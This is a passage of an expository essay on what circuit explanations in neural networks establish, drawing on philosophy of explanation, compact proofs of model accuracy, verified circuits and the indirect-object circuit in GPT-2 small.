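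When the units outside a circuit are set to reference values, adding a unit to the circuit can also stop it from reproducing the network's answer, and adding another can restore that answer. In the toy network, an input that gives (1, 1, 1, 0) produces a "yes" with a score of 1. The circuit containing only h1 also answers "yes" when the other units are set to zero. Adding h3 to the circuit lowers the score to −1 and changes the answer to "no", and then adding h2 changes it back to "yes". A researcher who tested the circuit of h1 and h3 might conclude that neither unit explains the answer, although h1 alone passes the same test.

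Fixing over all settings is different. If h1 and h2 fix "yes" whatever h3 and h4 do, they still fix it when we also hold h3 at its actual value, because this only removes possibilities. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if enlarging a circuit can never turn a pass into a failure. They prove that their combined test, which varies both the inputs and the outside activations, is monotonic under two conditions. The range of outside activations must cover the range of inputs, and any two partial states that the network can reach must also be reachable together. Our network breaks the second condition, since some inputs switch h3 on and others switch h2 off, but no input does both.

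### What follows from a description?

Once we know that a circuit's state fixes an output over some range, we can ask why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* suggests asking of any such pattern whether it is a logical truth, a result of causal laws or a matter of metaphysical necessity. For the pair h1 = h2 = 1, "yes" follows by arithmetic only if we add premises, because the statement that h1 and h2 are on doesn't mention a score or an answer. We need three: the formula for z, the rule that a positive score gives "yes", and the fact that every unit is either 0 or 1. The last is easy to overlook, but if h3 could be 2, z could be −1 with both h1 and h2 on.

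Modal determination can thus hold without logical determination. The pair fixes the answer in the network even if no one has written down enough premises to derive it. Logical determination is a relation between statements, so it depends on what the description includes.

The reverse can also happen. If the description includes the premise that h2, h3 and h4 are off, "yes" follows from that premise and h1 = 1, although h1 = 1 doesn't fix "yes" over all settings. A researcher has to state this assumption, either as a premise in the description or as a limit on the range of possibilities. Kment (2017), in *Notes to Varieties of Modality*, points out that the two are generally equivalent, because making a kind of necessity relative to certain propositions amounts to considering only the worlds where those propositions are true.

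We can make an argument deductive by turning its assumptions into premises. Gijsbers (2011) argues in *Explanation and determination* that deduction is the most general kind of determination, because we can express any other kind as a deductive argument. If A caused B, for example, we can deduce that B happened from three premises: A happened, B would be caused to happen if A did, and whatever is caused to happen does happen. On this view, a theory of explanation that starts from deductions leaves out no real determination relation.

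Logical determination, however, includes much that isn't explanatory. We can sometimes deduce an earlier result from a later one, as with the logit gap and the probability ratio. Only one of our network's sixteen settings has a score of 4, so z = 4 and the formula logically determine the state of every hidden unit. Yet overwriting the score with −5 doesn't change any hidden unit. Such cases are also a problem for the deductive-nomological model, on which a scientific explanation is a deduction from laws and particular conditions.

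### Are a network's weights laws?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation* gives the form of a nomological explanation: an event of type F occurs; whenever an event of type F occurs, so does one of type G; therefore an event of type G occurs. We can easily write a circuit explanation in this form: units h1 and h2 are on; whenever they are on, the answer is "yes"; therefore the answer is "yes". This counts as nomological determination only if the second statement is a law.

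In some respects the weights act like laws. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) represents a network's computation as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones by a function. The activations are the values of the variables, and the weights are part of the functions. When a researcher sets h1 to zero, that variable's value changes, but the functions for the other variables stay the same. We can also use the weights to work out what would have happened on other inputs, as we can use the laws of motion to work out where a ball would have landed if someone had thrown it harder.

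But weights are also particular facts about one network. Training set their values, further training could change them, and a differently trained network has different ones. PhilPapers' *nomological necessity* gives the example that heating at constant volume necessitates higher pressure. Engineers cannot change that relation as they can change a network's weights.

The stiffness of a spring is a useful comparison. It is a particular fact about that spring, and it changes if someone overstretches it. Yet when we calculate how far the spring will extend under different loads, we treat the rule "extension equals force divided by stiffness" as the law for this spring. Weights can have the same double role:

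- If we ask why a network answered "yes" to one input and "no" to another, the weights are the same in both cases. They work as laws, and the activations are the conditions that differ.
- If we ask why one network answers "yes" and another answers "no" to the same input, the weights are among the conditions that differ. What the two cases share is the architecture, or only arithmetic and physics.

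Even if we treat the weights as laws, nomological determination is more demanding than modal determination over a dataset. Suppose that h3 could switch on without h2, but never does so on any of a researcher's thousand test sentences. Then h1 = 1 fixes the output as "yes" across the test sentences, but the weights allow an exception on the next sentence. If the earlier layer can never switch on h3 without h2, the weights support the claim that h1 = 1 fixes "yes", and the claim also holds for untested inputs.

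The laws of nature matter when we consider the machine that runs the mathematical network. The formula gives our input a score of 4 by arithmetic alone, but a chip could still output "no" if a stray voltage altered the memory that stores the weight on h1. The formula and input would still logically determine "yes", while the laws of physics and the state of the damaged chip would determine "no". Even in a healthy chip, a description of the physical state entails the output only when combined with the physical laws, so that state determines the output nomologically but not logically. Circuit researchers usually study the mathematical network and assume that the hardware computes it correctly, so by "given the laws" they normally mean "given the weights and architecture".

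### Fixing an answer and making a difference to it

We have already seen a head whose activation predicts the answer although nothing later in the network uses it. Such a component can even determine the answer. Suppose we add a unit h5 that an earlier layer computes exactly as it computes h1, but give h5 a weight of zero in the score. The weights then ensure that the answer is "yes" on every input where h5 = h2 = 1. This is nomological determination in the looser sense, although h5 has no causal role in the answer.

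*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives a simpler case. A classifier answers 1 if feature f1 is 0, and it never uses feature f2. In the cases that can arise, f1 is always 0 when f2 is 0, so f2 = 0 guarantees that the answer is 1. Cooper and Amgoud call this condition logically correct but superfluous as an explanation.

There can be very many such conditions. In another of their examples, a classifier uses only its last feature, which is always 1 if at least a certain number of the others are. With eleven features and a threshold of five, there are 252 ways to choose five of the first ten. Each choice fixes the answer when all five are 1, even though the classifier uses none of these features.

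Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to prefer the conditions that cover the most cases. Of the three possible cases in the simpler example, f1 = 0 covers two and f2 = 0 covers one, so the remedy selects f1 = 0. This works here only because the two features sometimes differ. If f1 and f2 always had the same value, both conditions would cover the same cases, and we couldn't tell from coverage which feature the classifier uses. We could tell by intervening, since changing f1 on its own changes the answer and changing f2 doesn't.

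A unit that the network uses may still make no difference to a particular answer. On our original input, switching off h1 lowers the score from 4 to 1, and the answer is still "yes". Changing any other single unit also leaves the answer at "yes", since switching off h2 gives a score of 2, switching on h3 gives 2, and switching off h4 gives 3. But switching off h1 and h2 together lowers the score to −1 and changes the answer to "no".

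So h1 = 1 guarantees "yes" across the reachable settings, yet on this input, changing h1 alone changes the score z but not the answer. Whether h1 "has a causal effect on the output" therefore depends on whether "output" means the score or the answer.

Conversely, a unit can make the difference between two answers without fixing either one. On an input that gives (0, 1, 0, 1), the score is 1. Switching off h4 lowers the score to 0 and changes the answer to "no". But h4 = 1 doesn't fix "yes" over any of the ranges in the table above. With the other units at zero, for instance, the score is −1.

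Fixing and difference-making explain different things about an output, and *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) separates them for classifiers in general. An abductive explanation gives conditions sufficient for the classifier's prediction, which shows why it made that prediction. A contrastive explanation shows why the classifier didn't predict something else, and so what would have to change for it to do so.

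Whether an answer requires a certain unit to be on is a separate question from both of these. Kovacs draws a related distinction between explanation, where the explanans constrains the explanandum, and ontological dependence, where the dependent thing constrains what it depends on. "Yes" doesn't require h1 to be on, because the setting (0, 1, 0, 1) also gives "yes". But on an input that gives (1, 0, 0, 0), switching off h1 changes the answer. So a unit can make the difference on one input even though the network can reach the same answer without it on another.

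On Gijsbers's theory, the premises of an explanation must entail the explanandum. They must also entail that, for each alternative in a stated set, the explanandum would no longer be certain under some intervention that brings that alternative about. He gives the example of Adam, who eats green and yellow fruit but detests orange fruit. It would be wrong to say that Adam ate an apple because it was green rather than yellow or orange, since he would have eaten a yellow one too. It would be correct to say that he ate it because it was green rather than orange.

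The same test gives different verdicts on claims about our network that look very similar:

- "The answer is 'yes' because h1 is on rather than off" fails, because on this input the answer is still "yes" when h1 is off.
- "The answer is 'yes' because h1 and h2 are both on rather than both off" passes. With both on, the score is at least 1, and with both off, it is at most −1.
- "The answer is 'yes' because h1 and h2 are both on rather than in any other combination" fails, because switching off only h2 leaves a score of 2.

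Causal claims therefore also need a stated range. To claim that a circuit fixes an output, we have to specify what may vary around the circuit. To claim that it makes a difference to the output, we have to specify which other states of the circuit we are comparing with the actual one, and what happens to everything else when the circuit's state changes.

The two claims also differ in what it takes to check them. A researcher needs only one extra run of the network to show that switching off h1 and h2 would have changed the answer on our input. Showing by testing that the pair fixes "yes" over all settings requires trying all four combinations of h3 and h4. With a hundred on-off units outside the circuit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to test, so the researcher would need a proof instead.

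## Can a circuit explanation be a proof?

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that we explain an event when we deduce it from laws of nature and a description of the circumstances. This deductive-nomological (DN) model is one of the most influential theories of scientific explanation. If the model is correct, a researcher who proves that a circuit determines an output has explained that output, provided that the network's weights can serve as laws.

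### Explanation as deduction

Hempel and Oppenheim begin with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room. It then rises quickly because the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass.

Some parts of this explanation describe the circumstances, such as the fact that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury. Others are laws about how glass and mercury expand. Together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise. In general, conditions C1 to Ck and laws L1 to Lr entail a sentence E, which describes the event. Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements:

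- E follows logically from the conditions and laws.
- The explanans includes general laws, and the deduction fails without them.
- Observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans.
- Every sentence in the explanans is true.

On this view, an argument that explains an event after it happens could have predicted it beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore regard many everyday explanations as incomplete. Someone might say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

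Most circuit explanations are too incomplete to prove what the network will output. Suppose we know that a previous-token head and an induction head are responsible for continuing A B C A B with C. We still can't deduce that C will have the highest logit, because we don't know how strongly each head acts or what the rest of the model contributes.

The toy network from the previous section allows a complete deduction. When h2 and h4 are on and h1 and h3 are off, its formula gives a score of 1, so the answer is "yes". If we accept the formula as a law for this network, the deduction meets all four requirements.

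### Hexed salt and the flagpole

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes two well-known problems for the DN model. Both involve arguments that appear to meet its requirements but don't explain their conclusions.

In an example from Henry Kyburg (1965), someone touches a sample of table salt with a witch's wand and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All salt hexed in this way dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this sample would dissolve, even though the hex did not make it dissolve.

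The hexed salt problem is easy to reproduce in a network. Suppose we add a unit h6 to the toy network, and no later unit uses its activation. We can prove from the weights that the answer is "yes" whenever h1, h2 and h6 are all on. This generalisation has no exceptions, and it entails the right answer for any input that turns all three units on, but h6 contributes nothing to that answer. A valid argument stays valid when we add premises to it, which is why the philosopher Wesley Salmon called irrelevancies "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

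The other problem concerns direction. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the law that light travels in straight lines. We can also deduce the height from the shadow's length, the angle and the same law. The height explains the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

The same reversal is possible in our network, where a score of 4 entails the state of every hidden unit but doesn't explain it.

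The flagpole problem is easier to solve for networks than for explanations in general. A network computes its activations in a known order, so we can require an explanation to cite only activations that come before what it explains. This condition comes from our knowledge of the computation, since the rules of deduction don't require this order.

We might try to solve the hexed salt problem by requiring that a proof contain no premise the deduction doesn't need. This would exclude h6 from the proof above. It wouldn't exclude h5, the unit from the previous section that always matches h1 but has a weight of zero in the score. If we prove "yes" from h5 = 1 instead of h1 = 1, the deduction needs the premise about h5.

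Some philosophers conclude that an explanation must be a deduction that also meets some further condition. Others doubt that it has to be a deduction, a question discussed in a later section.

### Proving that a transformer finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned an account of a trained network's mechanism into proofs about its behaviour. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLPs, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all possible sequences correctly.

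Gross and colleagues first used standard interpretability methods to find the mechanism. The head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4 on average. If a sequence contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets about 77% of the weight. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, so the one with the most weight usually gets the highest logit. The last number in the sequence also slightly affects the output through a path that bypasses the head.

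Gross and colleagues prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, which is the fraction of all sequences it answers correctly. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that a certain program, given the weights of any model with this architecture, never returns a figure above that model's true accuracy. The calculation is a run of that program on one model's weights. Gross and colleagues estimate the proof's length from the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and they call a bound tight if it is close to the true accuracy.

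The simplest useful proof is brute force, which means running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because brute force was not feasible for longer ones.

A shorter proof uses how attention works. Take the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20, and suppose for simplicity that the order of the first three numbers makes no difference. We can compare any wrong answer with 50 using a sum that has one term for each number in the sequence, and the wrong answer loses if the sum is negative. The sum for 12, 50, 31, 20 is the average of the sums for 12, 50, 12, 20 and 31, 50, 31, 20. If the wrong answer loses on both, it also loses on the original.

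The proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. Position does have a small effect in the real models, so Gross and colleagues assume the worst possible order. They call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

Even shorter proofs rely more on the mechanism. The head gives much less weight to small numbers than to large ones, almost regardless of which number comes last. So instead of checking each small number separately, Gross and colleagues group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the head copies the most harmful one. If the model would still answer correctly, they count every sequence the group covers as correct, and otherwise they count them all as wrong.

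This kind of worst-case assumption is called a pessimal ablation. The researcher uses whichever values do the most damage, instead of zeros or averages, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a favourable choice of reference values.

The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
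| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Most of that gap comes from sequences that the models answer correctly but the proof can't certify.

### Tight bounds and short proofs

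The brute-force proof gives the tightest bound in the table but explains the least, because it treats the model as a black box. A short proof isn't necessarily explanatory either, since we can prove in one line that a model's accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any model.

Gross and colleagues therefore consider a proof's length and tightness together. They also count its "unexplained dimensions", the number of values still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct. The brute-force proof leaves 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 logits on every sequence. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic proof about 2¹³. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise treat compact proofs as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

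Differences among the 151 models support this use of proofs. Some of the short proofs replace the head's full table of attention scores with a single pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores. The guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for models that fit this pattern more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. For one type of proof, how closely a model fit the pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

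However, a good explanation can still give a weak bound. The last two rows of the table differ in how the proofs handle sums. Suppose f is 0 in one case and 10 in another, while g is 10 in the first and 0 in the second. Their sum is always 10, but adding the smallest value of f to the smallest value of g guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimum. They knew where to do this because they understood which parts of the model barely vary with certain inputs. The guaranteed accuracy doubled even though their account of the mechanism was the same in both rows, so the bound depends on how skilfully someone uses an explanation as well as on the explanation itself.

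Proofs can also help researchers choose between competing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concerns networks that learn to combine operations such as rearrangements of four or five objects. It converts a new explanation and an earlier one into proofs, and the new one gives tighter bounds on accuracy with shorter proofs. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy. For the others, a loose bound could mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or that nobody has found a good enough proof.

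### Circuits that come with a guarantee

The proofs for the largest-number task concern a whole model's accuracy. The verified circuits of Hadad and colleagues, from the previous section, instead come with a guarantee that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's, either when the images change slightly or when the activations outside the circuit vary.

To check a guarantee, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then use the verifier to determine whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. One query can test both kinds of variation together.

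The networks are small. The one for handwritten digits has hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons, ten output neurons and 10,479 trainable parameters. (Hadad and colleagues count 31 neurons, but the layers add up to 34.) The other networks have 8 to 72 filters, which are pattern detectors applied across an image. Each circuit covers only three test images and their near neighbours. For digits, the main experiment allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01, with a tolerance of 2 logits.

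The next table shows what happened when Hadad and colleagues changed the size of that neighbourhood. The ordinary circuits come from tests on only the three images.

| Largest change to each pixel | Ordinary circuits that pass | Average size of a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 neurons |
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons |
| 0.05 | 0% | 28.8 neurons |

With changes of up to 0.05, the verified circuits contain most of the network. A guarantee over a wide enough range may require a "circuit" so large that it hardly identifies any part of the network as responsible.

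The results also depend on which behaviour the circuit has to explain. In the main experiment, the verifier compared only the logit of the correct digit, so a circuit could pass even if another digit's logit became higher. In a further experiment, Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct digit to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, which still left the other eight digits unchecked. Under this test, 73% of ordinary circuits passed. Ordinary circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for verified circuits. Ordinary circuits were thus much better at preserving the correct digit's lead than its exact logit.

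Hadad and colleagues also show how hard it is to keep irrelevant components out of a circuit. They describe a network that takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs x₂. It combines three components with "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One component carries x₂, and the other two both carry x₁, so they cancel out. Removing any single component from the full circuit makes the output wrong, so each appears necessary. But we can remove both copies of x₁ together and still get the right output.

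A circuit is subset-minimal if removing any group of its components makes it fail. Requiring this rules out the cancelling pair. But the same network has a component that carries "x₁ exclusive-or x₂", which also gives x₂ when combined with one copy of x₁. That circuit is subset-minimal too, and it shares no components with the circuit that contains only the x₂ component. We can prove that each circuit always gives the network's output, so we can't use the proofs to decide which one explains it.

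### Larger models

Verifiers struggle with large models partly because exact verification is NP-hard, even for the kind of network Hadad and colleagues studied. This means that no known method is fast in every case. In their main experiment, which limited each query to 45 seconds, between 1% and 5% of the checks on ordinary circuits timed out, even though the networks were tiny.

The bottleneck for compact proofs is instead human labour. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, including those for networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock.

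Software might eventually do some of this work. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, to verify theorems about how many attention heads a one-layer transformer needs to represent certain functions. These theorems don't cover what a trained model does. A human expert must also check that each formal statement matches the researchers' claim in ordinary language, because Lean checks only that the proof is valid.

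Several recent projects get closer to practical language models by proving something more limited than that a circuit fixes an output:

- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees for pretrained transformers, but they concern attention. For example, they can show that the tokens a head attends to most stay the same for all inputs within a certain distance of the original.
- *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a discovery method's choice of components would survive a limited number of edits to the dataset. A choice can be stable in this sense without being correct.
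- *BlockCert* (2025) applies a theorem checked in Lean to TinyLlama, a small language model. The theorem relies on limits for the error in each block of the model, and these limits come from measurements, not proofs.
- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves that a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple program throughout a stated domain. One of its methods installs the program in the model as the circuit's attention mechanism, so the resulting proof explains the altered model and not the original.

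Faster computers may not be enough to prove that a circuit determines a behaviour of a leading language model. Gross and colleagues found that when they approximated several parts of their model separately, the worst-case errors added up to far more than the actual error, which made the bound useless.

Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, and an explanation leaves out twenty components that each shift the lead by 0.2, up or down. If all twenty shifts go against the right answer, they add up to 4 logits and reverse the result, so we can't prove that the right answer keeps its lead. But if each shift is independently and equally likely to go either way, the right answer loses its lead only about once in 5,000 cases.

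Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across layers. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about what typically happens. Such arguments would support an estimate of the model's accuracy but would not guarantee that accuracy.

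## What do ablation and patching show about causal determination?

Experiments on a large model take much less work than proofs. If a researcher ablates an attention head and the model stops preferring the right name, we naturally conclude that the head helped cause the preference. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation gives conditions under which that conclusion is correct.

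### Causes and interventions

According to Millière and Buckner, interventionists hold that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while all other variables in the system stay fixed. An intervention changes X from outside and can affect Y only through X.

For example, a falling barometer often comes before a storm, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down, so the needle isn't a cause of the storm. Older theories of this type defined causes by what people could bring about through free action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* finds that basis inadequate and argues that such theories are better stated in terms of interventions.

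Neural networks suit this theory unusually well because a researcher can set one activation to an exact value, leave the weights unchanged and run the same input again.

Most ablations, however, let later components respond, so they measure a component's total effect. Suppose one head directly adds 2 to the lead of "Anna" over "Tom" and also activates a later head that subtracts 1.5. Ablating the first head lowers the lead by only 0.5. To measure its direct effect of 2, the researcher has to hold the later head at its original activation.

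Woodward's criterion for X causing Y is easy to satisfy. It requires only that some intervention on X would change Y, not that X guarantees Y, and setting almost any head's output to a huge value would change the logits. So we learn little from "this head is a cause of the answer" until we know which intervention changes the answer, on which inputs and by how much.

### The indirect-object circuit

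Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to answer these questions for a whole circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model had to predict the next word in text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

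Across 100,000 sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56, and the right name's average probability was 49%.

A simple algorithm is enough for the task: find the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues propose that three main groups of heads carry it out:

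- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the next group pay less attention to "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching. This method changes a head's activation only along chosen paths, such as those that lead to the logits without passing through another attention head, which separates the head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. They then tested the proposed roles separately. For example, when they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less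 than 20% for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some of the others help detect the repeated name through an induction mechanism, and some make the right answer less likely. Since each head matters only at certain positions in the sentence, the circuit uses just 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' activations with averages over sentences that have the same template but three different names. These averages contain no information about which name occurs twice, but they keep what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

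The "circuit alone" also includes every MLP in the model, because Wang and colleagues did not replace them in the test. In a separate experiment, they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, and the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only together with the MLPs.

### Three scores and what they test

F(C) is the average lead of the right name when a circuit C runs alone, and F(M) is the average lead in the full model M. C∖K is the circuit with the set of components K also knocked out, and M∖K is the model with K knocked out. Wang and colleagues define three criteria.

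**Faithfulness** is the size of the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. It tests whether the circuit is sufficient, meaning that it still produces about the usual lead when everything outside it has its reference value. For IOI, the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's lead.

**Completeness** requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit's components. It tests whether the model depends on these components as the circuit does. If removing K reduces the model's performance much less than the circuit's, something outside the circuit can perform K's function.

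**Minimality** requires that for every component v, there is some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. This tests whether v makes a difference in at least one condition, though not necessarily when the rest of the circuit is intact.

Suppose a model has two pathways, A and B, and gives the right name a lead of 3 as long as either works. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful. But if we knock out A in both the circuit and the model, the circuit's lead falls to 0 while the model's stays at 3, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both pathways is complete. It is also minimal, because once B is gone, knocking out A lowers the lead by 3.

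The IOI circuit did less well on completeness than on faithfulness. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps between circuit and model. When they searched for the most damaging subsets by adding one component at a time, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. The worst subsets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not usually say what those heads had in common.

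In the minimality test, every component changed the lead by at least 1% of its original size under some condition. This rules out idle components, but 1% is a low threshold.

Faithfulness alone can favour the wrong circuit. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, without the heads that push against the right answer or those that can replace the name movers. Its lead was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But knocking out random subsets or whole groups of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

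Later researchers often use the same words for different tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), whose results for small sets of neurons belong to the next section, puts faithfulness on a scale:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average of whatever the researcher measures, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. To measure completeness, the researcher ablates the circuit and scores the rest of the model on the same scale, so a perfect score is 0. This tests Wang and colleagues' criterion for only one choice of K, the whole circuit, so a circuit could pass and still fail badly for some smaller K.

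The meaning of "minimality" has changed even more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it is the fraction of the model's connections that the circuit contains. A circuit with a low fraction is small, but some of its connections may still make no difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict the model's mistakes. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name once more didn't have this effect. Wang and colleagues concede that people could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their claim about repetition without depending on any reference values.

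### The reference values help to define the task

The IOI circuit's score of 87% depends on how the test is run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the details of the test and found that the score could rise above 100% or fall below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0% means that it favours the wrong name.

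Several apparently minor choices mattered:

- Cutting connections outside the circuit, instead of replacing whole heads, gave much higher scores. When Miller and colleagues also respected the positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, even though this test best matches what Wang and colleagues proposed.
- Replacing activations with those from a single sentence with three different names tended to give lower scores than using averages over many.
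- Ablating at every position in the sentence, instead of sparing the positions specified in the circuit, also lowered the scores.
- Scores were higher for sentences that mention the wrong name first than for those that mention the right name first.

The circuit's score even depended on whether researchers averaged before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both. If we average the leads first, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. If we first calculate a percentage for each sentence, we get 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

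A good average can also hide poor matches. In the IOI data, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

Different choices of reference values have different drawbacks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Averages and activations from other inputs keep the model closer to its usual state, but they also preserve whatever those inputs have in common, so part of the computation goes untested.

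Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Replacing this connection's activation with zeros destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing the activation with one from another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the connection out. The two methods therefore give different circuits, each correct for a different task.

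The same is true of IOI. Zeros are suitable reference values if we want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while averages over other IOI-like sentences are suitable if we take that for granted and want to know why the model outputs this name rather than the other. As the toy network showed, a causal claim compares the actual state with an alternative, and the reference values supply that alternative.

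Not every discrepancy is harmless, however. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) studies a method that trains a model further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. It reports that on one task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 when averages replaced the reference activations used to find them. The circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. A researcher who had tested only Llama-3.2-1B might have thought that the choice of reference activations hardly mattered.

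More favourable reference values don't always help either. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits make the same mistakes as the models they come from. The IOI circuit matched the model's errors only 14.2% of the time. Large gaps remained for IOI even with optimal ablation, in which a training procedure finds the constants that bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a position to the circuit raised the agreement on errors to 75.1%, which suggests that the original circuit left out components that matter when the model goes wrong. The model prefers the wrong name in fewer than one in a hundred IOI sentences, so an average over all sentences would barely reflect the circuit's failure to match these errors.

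### Other heads take over

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and Wang and colleagues added eight of them to the circuit as "backup name movers".

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that disables parts of a network at random and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues (2023) later found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout. When they ablated a layer, later parts of the model typically restored about 70% of the original output.

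Compensation is a familiar problem for theories of causation. Suppose an assassin shoots a politician, and a second assassin would have fired if the first had not. The politician would have died anyway, yet the first assassin caused the death. Similarly, the small effect of ablating the name movers doesn't show that they contribute little in an ordinary run.

Woodward's criterion gives the right result here because it holds other variables fixed. Suppose the name movers usually contribute a lead of 3 and the backups contribute nothing. If we ablate the name movers and let the backups respond, the backups might supply 2.85, so the lead drops by only 5%. That drop measures how well the model compensates for damage. If we instead hold the backups at their usual activations, we lose the whole lead of 3, which is what the name movers were contributing before the ablation.

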